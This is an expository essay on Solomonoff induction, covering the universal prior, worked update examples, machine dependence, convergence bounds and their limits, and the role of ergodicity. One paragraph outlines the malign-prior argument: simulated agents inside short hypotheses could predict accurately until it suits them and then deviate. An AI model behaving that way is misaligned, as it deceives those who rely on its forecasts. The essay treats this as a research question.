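# Solomonoff induction, ergodicity and the malign-prior argument

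## How Solomonoff induction makes predictions

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical method for predicting how a sequence of symbols will continue. It considers every computer program that could have produced the symbols seen so far, gives shorter programs more weight, and uses the weighted programs to assign a probability to each possible next symbol. The American researcher Ray Solomonoff (1926–2009) developed it in the 1960s. No computer can carry it out exactly, so its advocates use it as an idealised standard for judging methods that computers can run.

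Solomonoff wanted a general theory of inductive inference, meaning reasoning from what someone has observed to what they have not. *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (Solomonoff, 1964) offered several models of it, one of them Bayesian, but few rigorous results. All the models address the same task, which *Abstracts of Selected Publications* describes as extrapolating one very long sequence of symbols that presumably contains all the relevant information. Solomonoff thought that almost every problem of induction could be put in this form. For example, a weather record or a series of laboratory readings can be written as a string of 0s and 1s, and a forecast is then a probability for the next bit. In 1978, he proved that the expected total squared error of Solomonoff induction stays finite if the data follow any computable probability rule.

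### Machines, programs and description length

Solomonoff induction needs an exact definition of a program, which Alan Turing supplied in 1936. A Turing machine is an imaginary device with an unlimited tape, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a fixed table of rules. According to the Church–Turing thesis, such machines can compute anything that a person could compute by following a fixed procedure. Some Turing machines are universal, meaning that they can imitate any other Turing machine when given a coded description of it. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) compares a universal machine to an ordinary computer, whose fixed hardware behaves like a different machine for each piece of software.

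For sequence prediction, the universal machine reads its input tape and writes its output tape in one direction only, so it can never change a bit it has printed. The bits on the input tape are the program. A short program can print forever, because a loop takes few bits to write.

The description length K of a string x is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that makes a fixed universal machine U print x:

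K(x) = min { length(p) : U(p) = x }

Rathmanner and Hutter compare a thousand 9s in a row with a thousand random digits. A one-line loop produces the 9s, but almost certainly no program for the random digits is shorter than one that contains all thousand of them. The phrase "a random thousand-digit number" does not help, because it fits a vast number of strings. The same measure applies to rules that assign probabilities to sequences. If μ is such a rule, K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that computes those probabilities.

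### The prior and one update by hand

The Solomonoff prior, or universal prior, assigns to each finite string x the number

M(x) = Σ 2^(−length(p)), summed over all programs p whose output begins with x.

To prevent double counting, Solomonoff's *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction* includes a program in the sum only if dropping its last bit leaves a string whose output no longer begins with x. The sum M(x) is then the probability that the machine's output begins with x when each bit of the input tape is chosen by a fair coin toss. A particular 5-bit program appears at the start of the tape with probability 1/32, and a particular 12-bit program with probability 1/4096.

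Prediction is a ratio of two such sums. Having seen x, the method gives the next bit the probability

M(1 | x) = M(x1) / M(x),

where x1 is the string x followed by a 1.

Suppose, to keep the arithmetic small, that only three programs have output beginning with 0101, and that each of them prints its whole sequence without reading any further input. Program A has 5 bits and repeats the block 01 forever. Program B has 8 bits and repeats the block 01011. Program C has 12 bits and prints 0101 followed by nothing but 1s. (The lengths are invented; on a real machine they would depend on how the machine encodes its instructions.)

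| Program | Length | Weight | Share after 0101 | Next bit | Share after 01011 | Next bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 bits | 128/4096 | 88.3% | 0 | refuted | – |
| B | 8 bits | 16/4096 | 11.0% | 1 | 94.1% | 0 |
| C | 12 bits | 1/4096 | 0.7% | 1 | 5.9% | 1 |

After 0101, the weights add up to 145/4096. Programs B and C continue with a 1, so the probability of a 1 is (16 + 1)/145, about 12%. If the next bit is a 1, it permanently rules out program A, regardless of its length. The other two programs keep their original weights, which now total 17/4096, so the probability that the following bit is 0 is 16/17.

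Program B has 16 times the weight of program C both before and after the update, because it is four bits shorter and both programs fit the data. Data change the ratio of two deterministic programs' weights only by contradicting one of the programs. If two programs correctly predict the first million observations but disagree about the next, the ratio of their weights stays the same until that next observation.

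Such predictions are usually scored by log loss, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to what happened, measured in bits. The loss on the surprising 1 was log2(145/17), or about 3.1 bits, whereas the loss on a 0 would have been about 0.2 bits. The total log loss of M on a string x is −log2 M(x), because multiplying the successive conditional probabilities gives the probability of the whole string.

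### The same prior as a mixture of hypotheses

Programs A, B and C are deterministic, and much of what people want to predict looks random. Take a bent coin that lands on 1 seven times in ten. No short program prints the exact record of a thousand tosses. A program can, however, fall into two parts: an opening that describes the rule "print 1 with probability 0.7", and a tail of arbitrary bits that the rule uses as its source of chance. Adding up the weights of all the tails that lead to x gives exactly the probability of x under the rule, and the opening contributes a constant factor. Grouping every program by its opening turns the sum into

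M(x) = Σ w(ν) ν(x),

where ν runs over probabilistic hypotheses and w(ν) is the prior weight of each. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* derives this form directly from the coin-tossing picture, with w(ν) as the chance that random bits begin with a description of ν. The more common choice is w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν)). The two choices do not give identical numbers, but the resulting mixtures stay within a constant factor of each other on every string. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, states the general result: varying the universal machine in the first definition yields the same family of functions as varying the weights, by any computable rule, in the second.

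In the mixture form, learning is ordinary Bayesian updating. Each new bit multiplies every hypothesis's weight by the probability that hypothesis gave the bit, and the weights are then rescaled to sum to one. The prediction is the average of the hypotheses' predictions under the current weights. Suppose the bent-coin rule takes 10 more bits to describe than the fair-coin rule, so it starts with about a thousandth of the weight. If the coin is bent, each toss favours the bent-coin rule by 0.12 bits on average, and the two rules have equal weight after about 85 tosses. This evidence accumulates gradually, whereas a single bit was decisive in the three-program example.

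Advocates read the weighting as a formal version of Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simple explanations. Sterkenburg doubts that simplicity explains M's success. M succeeds eventually because, for each hypothesis ν in the mixture, M(x) never falls below a fixed fraction of ν(x), and this holds for any weights as long as none is zero. He also points out that biased random input can generate the same family of functions, and that the exact link between probability and length then disappears. He seems right about eventual success. But the weights still govern early predictions, and they continue to matter when hypotheses fit the data equally well, as programs B and C did.

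### Missing probability and why no computer can find M

Some programs print part of a sequence and then compute forever without printing anything more. Add to the example a program of 9 bits that prints 0101 and falls silent. It raises M(0101) from 145/4096 to 153/4096, yet adds nothing to M(01010) or M(01011), which still total 145/4096. About 5% of the probability has gone to neither continuation. In general M satisfies only

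M(x0) + M(x1) ≤ M(x),

and mathematicians call a function with this property a semimeasure, as opposed to a measure, for which the two sides are equal. *A Technical Introduction* likens the shortfall to the possibility that the universe ends at any moment. Sterkenburg finds such readings strained, since one could encode the end of the universe in the sequence like any other event, and he treats the semimeasure as a technical necessity. Solomonoff removes the shortfall by normalisation: he rescales the two continuations at each step so that their probabilities sum to one.

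The silent programs have to stay in because no general procedure can identify them all. Such a procedure would have to tell whether a running program will ever print another bit, which Turing's work on the halting problem rules out. For the same reason, M itself can only be approximated. One can run all programs in parallel and add 2^(−length(p)) to a total whenever some program p prints x. The total approaches M(x) from below, but nobody can ever tell how far it still has to go, because a short program that has printed nothing for a million years may still print x. Functions that can be approximated from below in this way are called lower semicomputable. Strictly, the hypotheses in the mixture are all the lower semicomputable semimeasures. This class includes every computable probability rule, and a computer can list its members, which is impossible for the computable rules alone.

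M's predictions are harder to approximate than M itself, because each is a ratio whose numerator and denominator both keep rising as the estimates improve. Sterkenburg gives a short proof that the predictions cannot be lower semicomputable. If they were, one could build a sequence by writing 1s until the rising estimate of the probability of another 1 passed one half, then writing a 0, and repeating. This procedure is mechanical, so the sequence is computable and M's predictions should converge on it. But at every 0, M gives a probability above one half to a 1, so the predictions cannot converge. They can therefore be approximated only by a series of estimates that eventually settles, with no assurance that each estimate is better than the last.

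Any method that learns every computable sequence must be uncomputable, however it is designed. The argument goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Given any predictor that a computer can run, a program can build a sequence by choosing at each step a bit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most one half. The sequence is therefore computable, but the predictor's log loss is at least one bit at every step, so it never learns the sequence.

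Solomonoff did not regard this as an obstacle in practice. He proposed using the available time to search for the programs with the most weight that fit the data, then predicting with those. Sterkenburg objects that any such approximation gives up the universal reliability that made M attractive, and that every computable predictor counts as an approximation to M on some universal machine. His second point depends on how freely the machine can be chosen.

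### How much the choice of machine matters

All lengths, and hence all weights, are relative to the universal machine U. A different universal machine V assigns different lengths, but U can imitate V by means of an interpreter, a program of some fixed length c. Placing the interpreter in front of any program for V makes it a program for U, so

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c, and likewise M_U(x) ≥ 2^(−c) M_V(x).

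The constant c does not depend on x. This is the invariance theorem. The effect of the choice of machine on the description length per symbol therefore goes to zero as the sequence gets longer.

The invariance theorem settles much less about any particular prediction. If program C took 8 bits and program B took 12, a change of four bits in each, the probability that the next bit after 01011 is a 1 would rise from 1/17 to 16/17. A 100-bit interpreter, tiny by software standards, allows the weights to shift by a factor of about 10^30. Sterkenburg stresses that the gap between two machines can be arbitrarily large for a given sequence, and that even in the long run the theorem does not force two versions of M to agree in their predictions on every sequence.

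For any string, however complex, there is a universal machine on which its description length is 1, but such a machine would need the string built into it. Rathmanner and Hutter call these extreme cases a philosophical nuisance. They propose using only "natural" machines, those for which a short interpreter exists on some agreed reference machine, but concede that no agreed reference machine exists and that the search for the most natural one is circular. Solomonoff welcomed the freedom to choose a machine. A researcher who already knows something about a field can build that knowledge into the machine by giving useful concepts short codes, which shortens the description of the true hypothesis and reduces the error. On that view, M is a family of priors, and choosing one is a substantive judgement about what the world is like. Sterkenburg makes nearly the same point, but as an objection to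 the claim that the method is universal.

### Two questions about the method

M learns from a trajectory, the single sequence of observations that a predictor or agent receives. It has no second run of history to compare with the first, and when the predictor also acts, some of its actions may prevent it from making observations it would have needed. How much can M learn from one trajectory, and what must be true of the world for what it learns to be useful?

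A separate doubt is whether the programs that carry the most weight deserve trust just because they are short and have been right so far. Nothing in the definition of M restricts what a program computes before producing its output. A short program might simulate an entire universe whose inhabitants evolve, reason and want things, and its output might depend on what they do. In this literature, a consequentialist is an agent inside a hypothesis that chooses its outputs for their effects. If such agents worked out that someone was relying on M, they could predict accurately for as long as it suited them and then deviate. This is the core of the malign-prior argument. A related term from machine learning is mesa-optimiser, which means an optimiser that has its own objective and was found by another optimiser or learning process. Humans are the standard example, since natural selection produced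 them but they plan for many things besides offspring.

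## What the prediction guarantee promises

A result going back to Solomonoff's 1978 theorem shows fairly exactly how much M can learn from a single trajectory. If a computable probability rule μ generates the observations, then M's total log loss over the infinite sequence is, on average, at most about K(μ) bits more than that of a predictor that knows μ. The proof is short and shows which assumptions the result needs.

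### From dominance to a bound on total loss

Take the mixture M(x) = Σ w(ν) ν(x) with weights w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν)). No term in the sum is negative, so deleting every term except the one for μ can only make it smaller:

M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)) μ(x), for every string x.

This inequality is called dominance. Under the coin-tossing definition of M it holds up to a constant factor, which adds a fixed number of bits to the bounds below. Taking minus the base-2 logarithm of both sides gives

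−log2 M(x) ≤ −log2 μ(x) + K(μ).

The left side is M's total log loss on x. The term −log2 μ(x) is the total log loss of an informed forecaster, who knows μ and announces its probabilities. M's total loss therefore never exceeds the forecaster's by more than K(μ) bits, however long x is. The argument so far assumes nothing about how x was generated, so, as Sterkenburg stresses, the inequality holds on every sequence, including those that μ did not generate.

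The next step averages over the sequences that μ does generate. After the past x_<t (everything before step t), M's expected excess loss on the next symbol is the relative entropy

d_t = Σ μ(a | x_<t) log2 [ μ(a | x_<t) / M(a | x_<t) ], summed over the possible next symbols a.

It is never negative, because no forecast does better on average than the true probabilities. The logarithms of the step-by-step ratios add up to the logarithm of the ratio for the whole string, as *Convergence and Error Bounds for Universal Prediction of Nonbinary Sequences* sets out line by line. Writing E for the average under μ,

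E[d_1 + … + d_n] = E[ log2 ( μ(x_1:n) / M(x_1:n) ) ] ≤ K(μ).

The right-hand side does not depend on the number of steps n, so the same bound holds for infinitely many steps. If an infinite series of non-negative terms has a finite sum, its terms must shrink to zero.

Relative entropy also bounds the squared differences between probabilities. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* (Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber, 2007) gives a bound of K(μ) ln 2 on the expected sum of all squared differences between M's probabilities and μ's. M's predictions therefore converge to μ's with μ-probability 1.

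The average is over all the sequences that μ could produce, but a predictor sees only one. Hutter and Muchnik (2007), in *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences*, give a bound that holds with high probability for a single sequence. They measure each error by the Hellinger distance, the sum of squared differences between the square roots of the probabilities. A forecast of 60% where the truth is 50% has an error of about 0.01. If K(μ) is 1000 bits, the expected number of errors at least that large is no more than about 69,300 over the whole infinite sequence. The probability of 71,300 or more such errors is below one in 20,000.

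### Counting mistakes

When μ is deterministic and gives probability 1 to a single computable sequence, the informed forecaster has no log loss, so M's total log loss is at most K(μ) bits. If someone always bets on the bit that M favours, each wrong bet means that M gave the true bit a probability of at most one half, which adds at least one bit to M's log loss. The bets can therefore be wrong at most K(μ) times, up to an additive constant.

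In the three-program example, suppose the 8-bit program B generates the data. M loses 4.8 bits in total on 0101, then 3.1 bits on the surprising 1, then 0.1 bits on the 0 that rules out program C. The total is 8 bits, the length of program B, and M loses nothing after that. Chernov and colleagues note that no method can do much better in general on binary sequences, because each observation gives at most one bit of information about the process.

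When the process is random, even the informed forecaster keeps making mistakes. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* shows that the number of extra mistakes M makes grows at most in proportion to the square root of the number the informed forecaster makes. With the bent coin that lands on 1 seven times in ten, the informed forecaster always bets on 1 and is wrong about 300,000 times in a million tosses. M then makes at most about 550 extra mistakes, multiplied by a factor that depends on K(μ). M's error rate therefore converges to the informed forecaster's.

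### What the proof assumes

Dominance requires μ to be one of the hypotheses in the mixture. This assumption is called realisability, and for M it holds whenever μ is a computable measure. The averaging step requires the data to come from μ. Adding up the logarithms uses only the definition of conditional probability, so the next symbol may depend on the past in any way. The proof does not assume independence, stationarity (statistics that stay the same over time) or ergodicity (averages over one long run that match averages over all possible runs).

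Suppose a process tosses a fair coin a million times and then repeats those tosses in order forever. Its rule changes after step one million, and each later symbol copies the one a million steps earlier. A short program still describes this process, so K(μ) and M's expected excess loss are both small.

The usual theory of learning from independent samples assumes much more than Solomonoff's theorem does. It assumes that every training example and test case is drawn independently from one fixed distribution, so performance on a held-out sample indicates performance on the next case. This allows a guarantee for a particular point in the sequence. According to Chernov and colleagues, the accuracy after n examples is typically of order 1/√n. They add that M's universality rules out useful statements of this kind. Some computable processes behave one way for an arbitrarily long time and then change,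 and no amount of past success excludes them all. Solomonoff's theorem doesn't require independent samples from a fixed distribution, but it bounds only the total error, not when the errors occur.

### How much depends on Solomonoff's weights

Most of the argument does not depend on programs. Every step of the proof still holds if any positive weight w(μ) replaces 2^(−K(μ)) and log2(1/w(μ)) replaces K(μ). For example, a forecaster who gives equal weight to four hypotheses, one of them true, has an expected excess loss of at most 2 bits in total. Any Bayesian mixture therefore converges without independence assumptions, provided that it gives the true hypothesis positive weight.

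Solomonoff's construction adds breadth, since every computable process gets some weight. It also makes the bound nearly as small as it can be for everything at once. For any computable assignment of weights P, a standard coding result gives

K(μ) ≤ log2(1/P(μ)) + K(P), up to a constant.

A different set of weights can therefore improve on Solomonoff's bound by at most about the number of bits needed to describe those weights. The improvement can still be large if the weights encode a lot of knowledge about the subject.

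The theorem also tolerates somewhat wrong weights, though it tolerates approximation less well. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) considers true processes drawn with probabilities at most C times the weights in the mixture, and a predictor whose expected log loss on data from the mixture is within η bits of the mixture's own. The penalty in total expected squared error is then at most

ln 2 · (√(log2 C) + √(Cη))².

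With C = 1024 and no approximation error, the penalty is at most 6.9. An approximation error of a hundredth of a bit raises the limit to about 28, because C multiplies η. An approximation that seems very accurate on sequences to which the mixture assigns high probability may be much less accurate on those the world produces.

### What the bound leaves open

M can incur nearly all the loss the guarantee allows in a single late step. Chernov and colleagues describe a process that prints l zeros and then 1s forever. Nearly all of its description is the number l, so K(μ) is about K(l). The strings "l zeros, then a 1" exclude one another for different values of l, so their probabilities under M cannot sum to more than 1. It follows that M gives the first 1 a probability of at most about 2^(−K(l)). For most values of l near a million, K(l) is at least about 20 bits, so M gives the switch a probability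 of roughly one in a million or less, even though its predictions of the zeros keep improving until then.

A long past often reduces the remaining allowance. After a past x, Chernov and colleagues bound the remaining excess loss by K(μ | x) + K(length of x), up to a constant, where K(μ | x) is the length of the shortest program that produces μ when given x. In the zeros example the first term is tiny, because counting the zeros at the moment of the switch gives l. The second term still allows the late error, because M is not given the information that this particular length is the important one.

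**Pasts and outcomes that do not occur.** The expected total weights each possible past by its probability under μ, so a terrible forecast after a very improbable past adds almost nothing. M can make such forecasts. For any computable μ that gives every string positive probability, Chernov and colleagues construct a computable sequence that repeatedly departs from μ's predictions. If a long stretch of that sequence occurred by chance, M would assign high probability to the sequence continuing. Its expected excess loss on the next symbol would be at least a fixed fraction of K(l), where l is the current step, and this grows without limit. Questions that never come up also add nothing to the total, so the theorem guarantees nothing about M's answers to them.

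Rare outcomes cause a related difficulty even after ordinary pasts. In an example from Hutter and Muchnik, a 1 appears at step n with probability 1/(2n³), and there is a 45% chance that no 1 ever appears. After a long run of zeros, M gives the next 1 a probability of at least the order of 1/n². Both probabilities go to zero, so their difference does too, as the theorem requires. But M's probability is too high by a factor that grows at least in proportion to n. Anyone who multiplies small probabilities by large stakes needs the ratio of M's probability to the true one to be close to 1, and the theorem does not guarantee this for outcomes that have not occurred.

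The error bound grows with K(μ), so it may be finite but too large to help. Assigning probability one half to every binary symbol loses one bit per symbol, so the bound guarantees nothing better than this until the sequence is longer than K(μ). The bound can also be far too pessimistic. Chernov and colleagues consider a random 512 by 512 pixel image in 24-bit colour, repeated forever. K(μ) is then about 6.3 million bits, and the original theorem permits errors on that scale. Their bound on future errors shows that M makes only a constant number of errors after the first image. The two bounds differ so much because a single observation here carries millions of bits.

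**Processes outside the class.** If no program computes μ, then μ has no guaranteed weight in the mixture and the proof of convergence fails. On individual sequences, M still comes within K(ν) bits of every computable rule ν. This helps when some computable rule forecasts well, but if none does, M may forecast badly too. Chernov and colleagues also point out that their bound on future loss still holds for an uncomputable process whose continuation after the observed past is computable.

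A world that reacts to M's forecasts will often fall outside the class, because the rule that generates its data depends on those forecasts, which no program can compute. In the worst case, the data follow Putnam's construction applied to M, and M's log loss is at least one bit at every step. This does not contradict the theorem, since the resulting sequence is not computable. No computable forecaster could do much better on this sequence. By dominance, the total loss of a rule ν is at most K(ν) bits lower than M's, so ν beats coin-flipping by at most K(ν) bits.

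### Random sequences on which M fails to converge

Convergence with probability 1 permits exceptions with total probability zero. It was natural to hope that these exceptions would all look abnormal in some way. The usual test of normality is Martin-Löf randomness. A sequence is random for μ if M(x_1:n) never exceeds some constant multiple of μ(x_1:n). Such sequences pass every effective statistical test, such as having the right long-run frequencies, and together they have μ-probability 1. Since M appears in the definition, one would expect M's predictions to converge to μ's on all of them. In 2003 Hutter asked whether this "textbook result" was true, in *An Open Problem Regarding the Convergence of Universal a Priori Probability*.

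Hutter and Muchnik showed that a universal mixture's predictions can fail to converge to the true probabilities on a random sequence. They built a sequence α from M's own values, choosing 0 as the nth bit if M gives the string so far followed by 0 a probability of at most 2^(−n), and 1 otherwise. This rule keeps M(α_1:n) at or below 2^(−n), so α is random for a fair coin. They then mixed M, at a weight of one ninth, with a semimeasure designed around α. The mixture still dominates every hypothesis, so it is universal. But it gives the coming 0 a probability of at least 2/3 at a fixed fraction of steps, those where α has a 0 followed by a 1, although the true probability is 1/2.

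The bound on total log loss still holds because, on a single sequence, gains at some steps can cancel losses at others. Only averaging over sequences rules this out. *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* had already shown that proofs from universality alone could not settle the question. The 2007 result covered some universal predictors, and Lattimore and Hutter extended it in *On Martin-Löf Convergence of Solomonoff's Mixture* (2013), showing that no universal mixture converges on all Martin-Löf random sequences.

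Hutter and Muchnik also found a predictor, W, that converges on all of them for every computable μ, but it does not dominate all the hypotheses that M does. The sequences on which M fails have probability zero under μ, so they should not worry a forecaster in practice. They do refute the stronger claim that M succeeds on every sequence that passes all effective tests of randomness.

### Whether the prior deserves to be called universal

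The choice of universal machine affects M's predictions, but a common defence is that the effect disappears with enough data. This defence rests on a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962. If every event with positive probability under p also has positive probability under p′, then with p-probability 1 the largest disagreement between p and p′ about any event goes to zero as the data accumulate. This is called merging, and it is stronger than agreement about the next symbol because the events may concern the entire future. Any two Solomonoff priors dominate each other, so they merge once normalised.

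Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, accepts this and turns to how the same people answer the complaint that M is uncomputable. The standard reply is that one can use a computable approximation. But by Putnam's argument, every computable probability measure gives probability zero to some computable sequence, and different approximations may rule out different sequences, in which case the condition for merging fails. Neth cites a theorem of Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart that if p gives positive probability to something that p′ rules out, p must also give positive probability to the same evidence driving p and p′ towards maximal disagreement.

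Defenders could allow only approximations that all rule out the same sequences. Neth replies that this requires assuming more about the world than that it is computable, which the universal prior was supposed to avoid. A referee suggested a better defense, that the uncomputable prior represents an agent's beliefs and the approximation is only a tool for calculating it. Neth doubts that a physical agent can have an uncomputable prior, but this depends on what it takes to have a prior, which he leaves open.

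Sterkenburg criticises two senses in which M might be called "universal". The first is that M succeeds whenever nature is computable, but this assumes that nature is computable, which is hard to evaluate. The second is that M does nearly as well as any method people could use. This seems to follow from the fact that M stays within a constant of every computable predictor on individual sequences, but if only computable methods are usable, M is not usable itself. A defender can answer that M is the best available compromise between breadth and computability. Sterkenburg thinks it achieves neither, and concludes that no universal prediction method exists. He adds that if one gives up on computability, a plain mixture of all computable measures is simpler than M and has no missing probability.

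The remaining defence treats M as an ideal that real methods can approach but not reach, like the perfectly rational agents that philosophers study. But no computable approximation keeps M's universal reliability, and Sterkenburg also objects that the theory gives no guidance on which approximations work better in the short run. He argues that this leaves roughly the advice to consider as many hypotheses as possible.

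I find both criticisms persuasive as objections to the label.

These points do not affect the theorem itself. Neth's dilemma concerns what approximations can guarantee, and does not imply that they will disagree. If two computable mixtures both give positive weight to the true process, each will converge to it with probability 1, by the same proof as for M. The guarantee for a predictor that someone can actually run therefore depends on whether its hypotheses include the true process and how much weight it initially gives that process.

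## Where ergodicity enters

Solomonoff's theorem assumes only that some program computes the probabilities of the data. Much of the statistical theory of sequences instead assumes that one long record is representative of the process behind it. A process is stationary if the probability of any given block of symbols doesn't depend on where in the sequence the block starts. Ryabko and Ryabko (2015), in *Predicting the outcomes of every process…*, call a stationary process ergodic if, with probability 1, the frequency of every finite block in a single run tends to that block's probability.

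George Birkhoff proved the ergodic theorem in 1931. Under this theorem, the average of the first n values of a stationary ergodic sequence of numbers tends to the expected value with probability 1. The average over time in one run therefore equals the average over all possible runs. If the process is stationary but not ergodic, the time average still converges, but its limit can differ from run to run.

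### A coin drawn once

Suppose someone picks one of two coins at random, with equal chances, and tosses it forever. One coin lands on 1 with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. Before the coin is picked, the probability of a 1 is 0.5 at every step, and any longer block of outcomes has the same probability wherever it starts, so the process is stationary. It is not ergodic, because the frequency of 1s in a single run tends to 0.9 or 0.1, while the average over runs is 0.5.

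A Bayesian forecaster who starts with weight one half on each coin predicts this process well. Each 1 multiplies the odds in favour of the 0.9 coin by nine, and each 0 divides them by nine. If the first three tosses are 1s, the forecaster gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.82 and 0.89 in turn. If nine of the first ten tosses are 1s, the odds favour the 0.9 coin by about 43 million to one. Since each coin starts with weight one half, the forecaster's total log loss is at most 1 bit more than that of a forecaster who knows which coin is in use, however many tosses there are. On average, the first toss accounts for 0.53 bits of extra loss.

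That comparison is with someone who knows which coin is in use. If "the true process" means the whole procedure, including the draw of the coin, the forecaster's probabilities are exactly right from the start and the extra loss is zero.

The average over runs, 0.5, cannot be learned from the record of tosses, because a run contains only one draw, however many tosses follow it. If the draw had favoured the 0.9 coin 99 times in a hundred, the average would be 0.892, but the tosses of a 0.9 coin, once drawn, would look the same. The forecaster in the example knows the average only from the prior weights, which happened to match the draw. Being unable to learn the average from the tosses does no harm to anyone betting on the coin in hand, but it matters a good deal to someone about to receive a second coin by the same procedure.

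Györfi, Morvai and Yakowitz (1998), in *Limits to consistent on-line forecasting for ergodic time series*, note that ergodicity is not vital for prediction, because a stationary process that is not ergodic is a mixture of ergodic ones. The forecaster observes only one component and has to predict just that one.

The two-coin process would become ergodic if, after each toss, there were a one-in-a-billion chance that someone draws a coin afresh. The frequency of 1s would then tend to 0.5 with probability 1. But the chance of even one new draw in the first million tosses is only 0.1%, so a million tosses will almost never show which of the two procedures is running. M doesn't require this information, because both procedures have short programs and both have weight in the mixture.

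### What computability replaces

Ergodicity is useful in statistics because it lets a forecaster learn without a list of hypotheses. To forecast what follows the last five symbols, the forecaster can find every earlier occurrence of the same five symbols and count what came next. Györfi and colleagues show that, for sequences over a finite alphabet, the ergodic theorem implies that such forecasts converge with probability 1 for any fixed length of context. The method works because each context keeps recurring and its past occurrences are representative.

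Counting fails when the next symbol may depend on the entire past, because an entire past never recurs. Boris Ryabko and David Bailey independently showed that no other method fully solves this problem. For every forecasting method, there is a stationary ergodic process of 0s and 1s on which, with probability at least 1/8, the forecast is off by at least 1/4 infinitely often.

The proof by Györfi and colleagues uses a hidden counter that goes from 0 to 1 to 2. From 2 upward, it either returns to 0 or rises by one, with equal probability. Each value has a fixed label, 0 or 1, and the forecaster sees only the labels. High values are rare, and the counter stands at 20 only about once in a million steps. The proof chooses the labels of the odd values one at a time so that the forecaster predicts badly. When the counter first reaches 20, for example, the next symbol depends on the label of 21,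 which the forecaster has never seen. If the forecaster is likely to give a 1 a probability of at least 1/4 at that moment, the proof sets the label to 0, which makes the true probability of a 1 zero. Otherwise it sets the label to 1, which makes the true probability one half. The resulting process is stationary and ergodic, yet it keeps reaching states about which the record contains no evidence.

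These errors become rarer as the sequence goes on. In 1988, Boris Ryabko also constructed a predictor whose time-averaged error tends to zero on every stationary process. According to Ryabko and Ryabko, his paper proved both results, so the averaging is unavoidable.

M's forecasts converge on computable processes without any averaging over time. Its total expected squared error is finite, so with probability 1 its forecasts are off by 1/4 or more only finitely often. The Bailey–Ryabko theorem also applies to M, so M fails on some stationary ergodic process in the way described earlier. That process cannot be computable, because M succeeds on every computable process. This includes the two-coin process, which is not ergodic. Ergodicity is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for M's forecasts to converge.

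Computability matters here mainly because there are only countably many programs, so each computable process can have a positive starting weight. Daniil Ryabko (2009), in *On Finding Predictors for Arbitrary Families of Processes*, notes that a Bayesian mixture over any countable class of processes merges with each of them, stationary or not, so that its probabilities even for events in the distant future converge to the true ones. He also proves a kind of converse, that if any predictor succeeds on every process in a class, then a mixture of countably many members of that class does too. This holds whether success means merging or accurate prediction on average over time.

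Without a countable list, merging can be impossible even for very simple data, such as tosses of a coin whose bias can be any number between 0 and 1. Laplace's rule forecasts the next toss by the frequency of 1s so far, after adding one imaginary 1 and one imaginary 0. Its forecasts of the next toss converge for every coin. But the rule is equivalent to a uniform prior over the biases, so it always gives probability zero to the statement that the long-run frequency will be exactly 0.7. If the coin does have bias 0.7, that statement has probability 1, and M gives it a probability that tends to 1 because the number 0.7 has a short program. Daniil Ryabko notes that no single predictor can merge with every coin, because it would have to give positive probability to every event that has positive probability under the true process, and it cannot do this for all coins at once.

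The processes on the list must also produce distinguishable data. *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* explains M's success by the fact that different computable distributions have different sets of random sequences. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates this with two coins, one that lands on 1 with probability 1/3 and another with probability 2/3. Either coin can produce any finite string, but the long-run frequency of 1s is at most one half with probability 1 for the first coin and probability 0 for the second, so a long enough run identifies the coin with near certainty.

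Computability is still an assumption about the world. Sterkenburg quotes the statistician Schervish, who remarked that, as far as he knows, nature is not subject to the same computability restrictions as statisticians. Even if the assumption fails, M predicts every stationary process on average, including those that no program computes. Daniil Ryabko points out that a mixture of simple processes, each with a finite memory and parameters from a countable set, predicts every stationary process on average. With rational parameters and suitable weights, a program can compute this mixture, so by dominance M's total log loss exceeds the mixture's by at most a fixed number of bits.

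### Hypotheses that differ only in the future

For every number d, M's list also contains the process described earlier that prints d zeros and then 1s forever. After a million zeros, every such process with d of at least a million fits the record perfectly, as does the process that prints only zeros. Like programs B and C, these processes keep the relative weights they had before the first observation, and further analysis of the same record can't change them.

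M's forecast at this point therefore depends on prior weights, which one can work out fairly exactly. Hutter (2009), in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, gives the general rule that M(x) is about 2^(−K(x)), but the exponent may be off by a multiple of the logarithm of the length of x. For a string of n zeros and a 1, that error can be as large as K(x) itself. A direct argument does better. A program that prints n zeros and then a 1 needs a description of n and a few fixed instructions, so

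M(n zeros, then 1) ≥ 2^(−K(n) − c)

for some constant c. The upper bound in the previous section has the same form. Since "print zeros forever" is a short program, M(n zeros) never falls below a fixed positive number. Dividing the first quantity by the second gives

M(1 | n zeros) ≈ 2^(−K(n)), up to a constant factor.

At a typical step n near one million, K(n) is at least about 20 bits, so the chance of a change is one in a million or less, as found earlier. But 1,048,576 is 2^20, which has a much shorter description than its neighbours, so M makes a change after exactly that many zeros far more likely, perhaps by a factor of a thousand, ignoring the constants.

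M also gives a much higher probability to a change somewhere in the next million steps than to a change at a typical one of them. The sum of 2^(−K(m)) over all m from 2^20 to 2^21 is 2^(−K(20)), up to a constant factor. K(20) is only several bits, so, ignoring the constants again, the chance is a fraction of one per cent. After a billion zeros, the chance of a change in the next billion steps is hardly smaller, because the exponent 30 is about as easy to describe as 20. By comparison, Laplace's rule after a million zeros gives a probability of about one half to at least one 1 in the next million steps.

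In *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform*, Kosoy compares the speed at which M becomes sure of an endless row of zeros to the inverse of the Busy Beaver function. That function gives the largest number that a program of a given length can produce, and it grows faster than any computable function. A 100-bit program can specify a step too distant to write in ordinary notation, and M still gives a change at that step a probability of about 2^(−100). Kosoy adds that surprises become rarer as the sequence goes on, and that the longer stretches without them look like growing reliability, although reliability improves very slowly.

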